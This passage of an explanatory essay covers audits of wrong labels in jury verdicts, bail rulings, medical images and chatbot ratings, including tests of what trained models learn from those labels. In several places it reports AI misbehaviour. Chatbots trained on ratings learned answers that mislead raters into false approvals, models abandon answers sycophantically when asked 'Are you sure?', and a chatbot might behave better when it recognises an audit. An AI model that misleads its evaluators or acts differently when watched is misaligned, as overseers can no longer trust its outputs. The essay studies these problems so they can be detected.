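Spencer also fitted a more detailed model, using the judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. It provides rare estimates of both error rates for real juries:

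| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilty defendants convicted, s** | 86% | 98% |
| **Innocent defendants convicted, f** | 25% | 37% |

On these figures, about 10% of the juries' convictions were false. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of 7 points on the juries' 25%, and the trials were not a representative sample even of the four places they came from. The model also treats the errors of judge and jury as independent, given the truth and their ratings of the evidence. Spencer calls this an oversimplification because strong but misleading evidence can sway both.

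"Innocent" in this model also may not mean T = 0. If a judge and a jury both acquit a guilty man because the evidence is weak, he may count as innocent in the model. Agreement may therefore be a better measure of whether verdicts followed from the evidence than of what happened.

### Using a model to search for wrong labels

Several methods use a trained model to find suspicious labels. The best known, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and flags cases where the prediction strongly contradicts the recorded label. This works well for isolated errors. If most pictures of cats are labelled "cat", the model will confidently predict "cat" for a cat labelled "dog".

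In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) tested the method on a dataset whose errors they had already found by hand. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years, and the project leader reviewed each page they rejected or doubted.

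About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including those on pages that fitted no category or more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Many errors followed a consistent pattern. Of the pages labeled as letters that the team could move to a better category, 84% were memos.

Confident learning missed most of these errors. The reviewers had found 11.8% of the labels on the 40,000 test pages wrong or doubtful. Depending on which of 11 models it used, the method estimated this share at 2.0% to 6.0%, and the pages it flagged contained only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. It found the fewest bad labels with LayoutLMv3, the model that predicted the recorded labels most accurately.

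Several hundred pages in the dataset are blank notices that an image is not available online, and most are mislabeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all of them learned this mistake, predicting "advertisement" for all 54 such notices in the test set. An error detector that relies on those predictions would accept the wrong label on most of the notices.

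Between 40% and 57% of the flagged pages had a bad label, so the method was several times better than picking pages at random. Similarly, in Guo's results, 61% of the ImageNet photographs that all 66 main classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall, but those photographs accounted for only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. Automated detection is therefore useful for finding some errors to fix but not for estimating how many there are.

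When the labels are verdicts, an audit that flags the labels a model considers unlikely could even flag mostly correct ones. In cases like A, the invented robbery cases with a confession, juries convict about 91% of defendants. A model trained on their verdicts assigns a high probability to convictions, although 35% of them are false, and a low probability to acquittals, although 87% of them are correct. An auditor who changed the flagged acquittals to convictions would add more errors than they removed.

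### Costs, and where each design fits

The effort differs greatly between designs. For a file of 10,000 labels, it might look like this:

| Design | Main cost | Use in courts | Use in rating work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random retest** | At least 400 reviews with better evidence, and more to compare groups | Where physical evidence or recordings survive | Where an expert can check the answer |
| **Known-truth controls** | Several hundred prepared cases and the raters' time | Mock trials and training exercises only | Most questions with a factual answer |
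| **Repeated judgments** | 20,000 extra ratings for three per item, or one form per jury trial | An optimistic estimate of accuracy | Finding careless or unreliable raters |
| **Automated detection** | Computer time and a review of the flagged labels | Finding unusual verdicts to read | Finding isolated slips |

Checking every label is rarely worth the effort. Before reviewing all 400,000 pages, Larson and Leach's project estimated the error rate from a sample of 16,000. For the same part of the dataset, the error rate was 8.1% in the sample and 9.0% in the full review, excluding pages that fitted several categories. The sample estimate was a little too low, possibly because reviewers notice more borderline pages when they see a whole category, but it took a twenty-fifth of the work.

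For rating work, the best combination is probably to include controls in every batch and have experts retest a random sample, with both sets of results broken down by style. The controls are inexpensive to repeat, which matters because raters' error rates can change as the chatbot trains. For the same reason, developers should keep adding wrong answers from the chatbot's latest version to the controls.

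Courts can't try an invented defendant before an unsuspecting jury, so they depend on retesting evidence. This works best for crimes that leave lasting evidence, and a sample divided by whether cases involved a confession or an eyewitness identification would be more useful than a larger undivided one. Asking judges for a private verdict takes little effort by comparison. Spencer suggests designing such studies to overlap with cases where the correct verdict later becomes known. The overlap would show how often judge and jury were both wrong, which can't be determined from their agreement alone.

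## Audits that test what the model has learned

An audit of the labels can show that 5% of the verdicts in a training file are wrong, but not what a model has learned from them. Auditors have to test the model itself to find out whether it repeats the juries' mistakes or corrects some of them, as a majority vote does.

### Cases where the verdict was wrong

Suppose auditors retest 400 robbery cases that the model never saw in training and find that 5% of the verdicts are wrong. Only those 20 cases can show whether the model follows the verdict or the truth, because the two are the same in the other 380. If the model's prediction matches the verdict in 16 of the 20, the rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. The auditors can conclude little beyond ruling out an even split. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would require about 60 wrong verdicts, which means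 retesting about 1,200 cases.

Even the 80% could be misleading. If 16 of the 20 errors are false convictions, a model that predicts conviction for every defendant also matches the verdict 16 times, without having learned anything about juries. Auditors can avoid this trap by fitting a regression to all 400 cases, a formula that relates the model's score to V and T together. Suppose the average scores are:

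| | Guilty (T = 1) | Innocent (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Convicted (V = 1)** | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| **Acquitted (V = 0)** | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The regression then gives

score = 0.30 + 0.48V + 0.08T

Among both guilty and innocent defendants, those the jury convicted score 48 points higher than those it acquitted. Among defendants with the same verdict, the guilty score only 8 points higher than the innocent. The model never saw these verdicts, so the 48 points must come from features of the record that correlate with jury decisions. If a model gave everyone the same score, both differences would be zero. The regression still relies on the 20 cases where the verdict (V) differs from the truth (T), so thousands more correct verdicts would hardly make it more precise.

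Burns and colleagues ran a version of the divergent-case test in which a small language model replaced the court as supervisor and a student model was trained on its labels. They knew the right answers, so they could measure how often the student agreed with the supervisor on questions the supervisor got wrong. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers lowered its agreement with the supervisor, mostly on those questions. In a few settings, the student's answers were correct more often than they matched the supervisor's. The test seems to have been proposed but not yet run for models of real court verdicts.

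Retesting only the cases where the model and the label disagree takes less work. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* did this for a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The study covered 736,083 images from a Chinese screening programme. Ophthalmologists who did not know the earlier results judged a random sample of the disagreements, and the researchers used the resulting error rates to correct the labels and rescore the system. This method shows how often a wrong label made the system look worse than it was. But it never examines images on which the system and the label made the same mistake, which are the cases that would show whether the system had learned the graders' errors.

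### When an honest model makes the same mistake

A model can match a wrong verdict even if it has learned to predict the truth. In the invented drug trials, the files with planted drugs looked just like the others, so even a model trained on the truth would match every false conviction. Divergent cases often include files like these, because whatever misled the court is usually still in the record. Auditors therefore can't conclude much from a high rate of agreement with wrong verdicts until they know how well a model trained on the truth could have done with the same files.

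They can find out by training one. Two copies of the same model learn from the same records, one with the verdicts as labels and the other with audited labels from a retest. The auditors then test both on further retested cases. Mistakes that both copies make probably come from the record, while extra mistakes by the copy trained on verdicts point to the adjudicator. With plenty of data and a 50% cut-off, three of the invented examples would come out like this:

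| Kind of file | Share guilty | Share convicted | Errors after training on verdicts | Errors after training on audited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robbery, confession after long questioning** | 40% | 87% | 60% | 40% |
| **Robbery, no confession but stronger other evidence** | 75% | 69% | 25% | 25% |
| **Drugs that an officer reports finding** | 98% | 95% | 2% | 2% |

The excess error is 20 points where there is a confession and zero elsewhere. This pattern is much better evidence than the total because it shows that the extra mistakes occur where a persuasive feature is present. The remaining 40% error rate in the first row comes from the limits of the record, so better labels alone would not reduce it.

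The two copies must learn from the same cases. If one trained on 10,000 verdicts and the other on 400 audited labels, the second might make mistakes because it had too few examples, which would hide the excess. *Accuracy Is Not Value* offers some hope that a modest number of audited labels can be enough. It proves, for a simple class of models, that unlabelled data can't reveal how much a student would gain from a given supervisor. Clean labels can supply the missing information, and the number needed depends on what is still uncertain rather than on the size of the student's internal representation. Whether this holds for large language models is an open question.

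Researchers have run this comparison in medicine, where laboratory tests can often settle what a doctor could only judge from an image. Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, trained four kinds of model to find cancer on the same MRI scans, taken from 75 men who later had their prostates removed. Each kind learned from different labels. One set came from radiologists, who had outlined suspicious areas on the scans. The others came from the removed tissue, which a pathologist or a previously tested AI system had examined under magnification.

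The radiologists had missed some cancers, and the areas they outlined had only about 75% of the volume found in the tissue. Models trained on their outlines did worse than models trained on the tissue labels, in tests on 40 more surgical patients and 275 men who had biopsies. The scans were the same, so the difference came from the labels. About a fifth of prostate tumours are barely visible or invisible on MRI, so some errors would remain even with perfect labels.

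This comparison probably understates the harm that ordinary radiologists' labels would do. Bhattacharya and colleagues had already removed the radiologists' false alarms by checking the outlines against the tissue and treating those without cancer as healthy. In earlier research they cite, 32% to 50% of suspicious outlines were false alarms.

Outside such settings, the labels needed for the comparison are rare. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects a dental infection on X-rays. In 34 of them, the answer treated as correct was someone's reading of the same image, or the reviewers could not tell where that answer came from.

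Vasquez proposed a grid that compares models trained on everyday or verified labels and tested on either kind. For the energy records, however, Vasquez trained models only on everyday labels, and they scored 0.37 on the hand-checked records. The models trained on verified labels used medical articles instead and scored 0.95 on broad categories. Medical articles may be easier to sort, so the grid doesn't show how much verified labels would have improved the energy results.

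*TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, recommends that evaluators who cannot get better labels test how their results change under different assumptions about the labels. This can show that a conclusion depends on those assumptions, but not which assumption is right.

### Why exonerations are not enough

A test built only from exonerations is seriously flawed, even though they seem to be a ready source of divergent cases. A model that calls everybody innocent would get a perfect score, as it would have on the South Korean acquittals.

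The cases are also unusual in ways that can make a model score badly even when its answer fits the evidence it was given. In many of them, officials had withheld evidence favourable to the defendant. That evidence is missing from the trial record, so a model given the record may be reasonable to agree with the jury. If the model instead receives a later account of the case, the wording may reveal that the person was innocent. A large language model may even recognise the names in a famous exoneration from its training data.

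The Virginia retest would make a better test set, because its sample did not depend on anyone's claim of innocence. Auditors could test whether a model gives lower scores to the 29 convictions the DNA called into question than to the 186 it supported. They would need usable trial records for both groups. Because the set would contain no acquittals, they could not use it to test whether the model had learned to repeat mistakes in the defendant's favour.

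### The same facts in a different presentation

Unlike a real jury, a model can judge the same case twice, so auditors write two versions of each case that differ only in presentation and average the change in the model's score across cases. They might change the wording of an answer, the advocate who wrote an argument, or how confident a witness sounds.

Each case is its own comparison, so differences in the strength of the evidence cancel out. Suppose auditors use 200 files and the more polished version scores an average of 6 points higher. If the changes in individual files have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is 1.96 × 20/√200, or about 2.8 points. The auditors don't need to know who was guilty, so this audit is much cheaper than a retest.

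The difficult part is choosing a change that carries no evidence. A change meets this standard if, given everything else in the file, it is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false. Polished writing may not qualify. In the earlier example, the chatbot polished 60% of its correct answers about leases and 30% of its wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, two models that, like the raters, can't see the leases would respond to polish like this:

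| Model | Score for a plain answer | Score for a polished answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the ratings** | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| **Trained on the truth** | 36% | 67% | 30 points |

A model that predicts the truth would therefore show most of the 40-point change too, because polish was evidence of the truth. Auditors can subtract the change shown by a model trained on audited labels, which leaves 10 points here. Or they can test features that are unrelated to the truth even in the training data, such as which party's argument comes first when a coin toss decides the order.

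*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of its answers. The paper argues that the question carries no information and that models treat it as a sign of error because of RLHF. But if users ask it more often after a wrong answer, it is weak evidence of an error, and some reconsidering is sensible. Checking whether the model mostly abandons wrong answers or right ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

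Auditors should also run the identical file twice, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its decisions. They also had each model decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments, and Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time at its higher reasoning setting. At that rate, two identical runs could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases, so chance could explain the whole 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 18% of its decisions when the order was reversed. Without arguments, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time at its own higher setting, so identical runs should disagree in no more than about 6% of cases. The order very probably affected Claude's decisions, unless the arguments themselves made its answers less stable.

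These experiments used general-purpose language models. Running the same pairs through a model before and after training on verdicts would show how much of its sensitivity comes from the verdicts, but this test is still a proposal.

### Training on one group of judges and testing on another

If a court assigns cases at random, every group of judges receives about the same mix of true and false claims. Auditors can then train a model on one group's decisions and test it on another's. With p(x) the same for both, any difference in how often they accept claims with record x must come from their error rates:

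q₁(x) − q₂(x) = p(x)[s₁(x) − s₂(x)] + [1 − p(x)][f₁(x) − f₂(x)]

Suppose 60% of robbery defendants with a certain kind of confession are guilty. One group of judges convicts 98% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent, and a more sceptical group convicts 90% and 30%. Their overall conviction rates are 91% and 66%. A model trained on the first group's verdicts would overestimate the second group's conviction rate by 25 percentage points, 20 of which come from innocent defendants. If the second group trusted confessions as much as the first, the model would predict both groups' verdicts equally well and the auditors would find nothing wrong, even though both groups convicted 80% of the innocent.

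Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, ran a test of this kind on bail rulings in Harris County, Texas, where magistrates decide whether a defendant can leave jail on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or must pay. The data covered about 22,000 cases and 21 magistrates. The researchers trained separate models on each magistrate's rulings, using facts such as age, charge and criminal history, then tested them on the other magistrates' cases, where they did substantially worse. For two of the magistrates, the rulings diverged in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

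When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, and different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but two people who refused a personal bond at the magistrates' overall rate of 82.5%, without reading the files, would agree 71% of the time. The matched cases were therefore probably not typical, and the gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number alone.

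Some of that gap may also come from facts missing from the data. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings contradicted every good model of that magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and traced every one in the sample to data errors, charges in other counties or details that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. Random assignment would balance such details on average, but matching on recorded facts can't.

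Courts that say they assign cases at random do not always do so, but auditors can check. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) tested random assignment in small claims courts in São Paulo. The researchers repeatedly redrew the cases within each district and assigned them to its judges at random. They then compared how much the ages of the politicians in the cases differed between judges in the real and simulated assignments. They used age because judges cannot influence it. The real differences were no larger than chance would produce.

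A rule can also make assignment non-random for only some cases. At Brazil's Supreme Court, a case related to an earlier one goes directly to the justice handling the earlier case. The data in *Assessing randomness in case assignment* (2018) did not show which cases had been assigned this way. Auditors would need to find and remove them before comparing justices.

Rating work avoids these difficulties because developers decide who rates what. They can assign answers to raters at random, split the raters into two halves, and train a reward model on each half's ratings. If the two models' scores differ mainly on long or flattering answers, the raters probably vary in how much length or flattery sways them.

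### Auditing ratings before and after training

For chatbots, auditors can combine several of these ideas and also measure how the answers change once training pushes towards approval. A full audit would go like this:

1. Set aside several hundred questions with checked answers, and keep them out of training.
2. Confirm that the chatbot, the reward model and the raters all receive the material they need to judge an answer.
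3. Have the chatbot answer the questions before training.
4. Give the answers to ordinary raters with their usual time limit, and to well-informed raters who have the sources and as much time as they want.
5. Train the chatbot on the ordinary ratings, then repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same questions. Nobody should know which version wrote an answer or judge the same question twice.
6. Compare accuracy and the rates of true and false approvals before and after, separately for each group of raters.

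Comparing the hurried raters with the well-informed ones shows why false approvals rose. If they rose only among the hurried raters, more time and better access to sources should help. If they rose in both groups, the new answers can mislead even someone who checks them, and the developers need a different source of labels.

Wen and colleagues ran most of this audit in 2024, with 250 questions per dataset, and found the large increases in false approvals described earlier. If 100 of the questions had wrong answers both before and after training, a rise in false approvals from 47% to 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. An audit of this size can therefore detect a large change but could easily miss a rise of five points.

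One of their measurements could serve as a warning before training starts. The programming model's reward depended on passing two simple tests. The raters' judgements had a correlation of 0.59 with that reward, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between two raters' judgements was 0.63. The simple tests therefore predicted a rater's judgement almost as well as another rater's judgement did, and better than the program's correctness did.

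Wen and colleagues did not include the well-informed raters, so nobody knows how far extra time would have protected people from the misleading answers. They also warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may be fooled in the same way. A probe of model internals that detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than chance on their model.

The experiment also shows why step 2 belongs in the audit. Chandna and colleagues discovered the missing text only after noticing that their retrained models nearly always chose the same letter. The starting model that came with the original code already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions, so counting its answers before training would have shown that something was wrong. Repeating such work is expensive for a university group. Each corrected training run took eight specialised processors about three days, and paying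 raters would add to the cost.

### What each audit would miss

| Design | Where researchers have run it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Divergent cases** | On labels from small AI models, by Burns and colleagues. For court verdicts, only proposed | Errors that no retest can detect. It also can't separate a poor adjudicator from a misleading record |
| **Audited-label comparison** | On prostate scans, by Bhattacharya and colleagues. For verdicts and ratings, only proposed | Mistakes that the audited labels share with the verdicts, and persuasive features too rare to appear in the audited sample |
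| **Paired presentation tests** | On general-purpose models acting as judges, by Suttle and Lillis. For models trained on verdicts, only proposed | Features that nobody thought to vary, and bias towards evidence that can't change without changing the facts |
| **Tests across adjudicators** | On bail rulings, by Manchanda and colleagues, who compared matched cases. The version with two groups of raters is only proposed | Any bias that all the judges or raters share |
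| **Before-and-after audit of ratings** | By Wen and colleagues, without well-informed raters. The full version is only proposed | Questions without a checkable answer, and a chatbot that behaves better when it recognises the audit |
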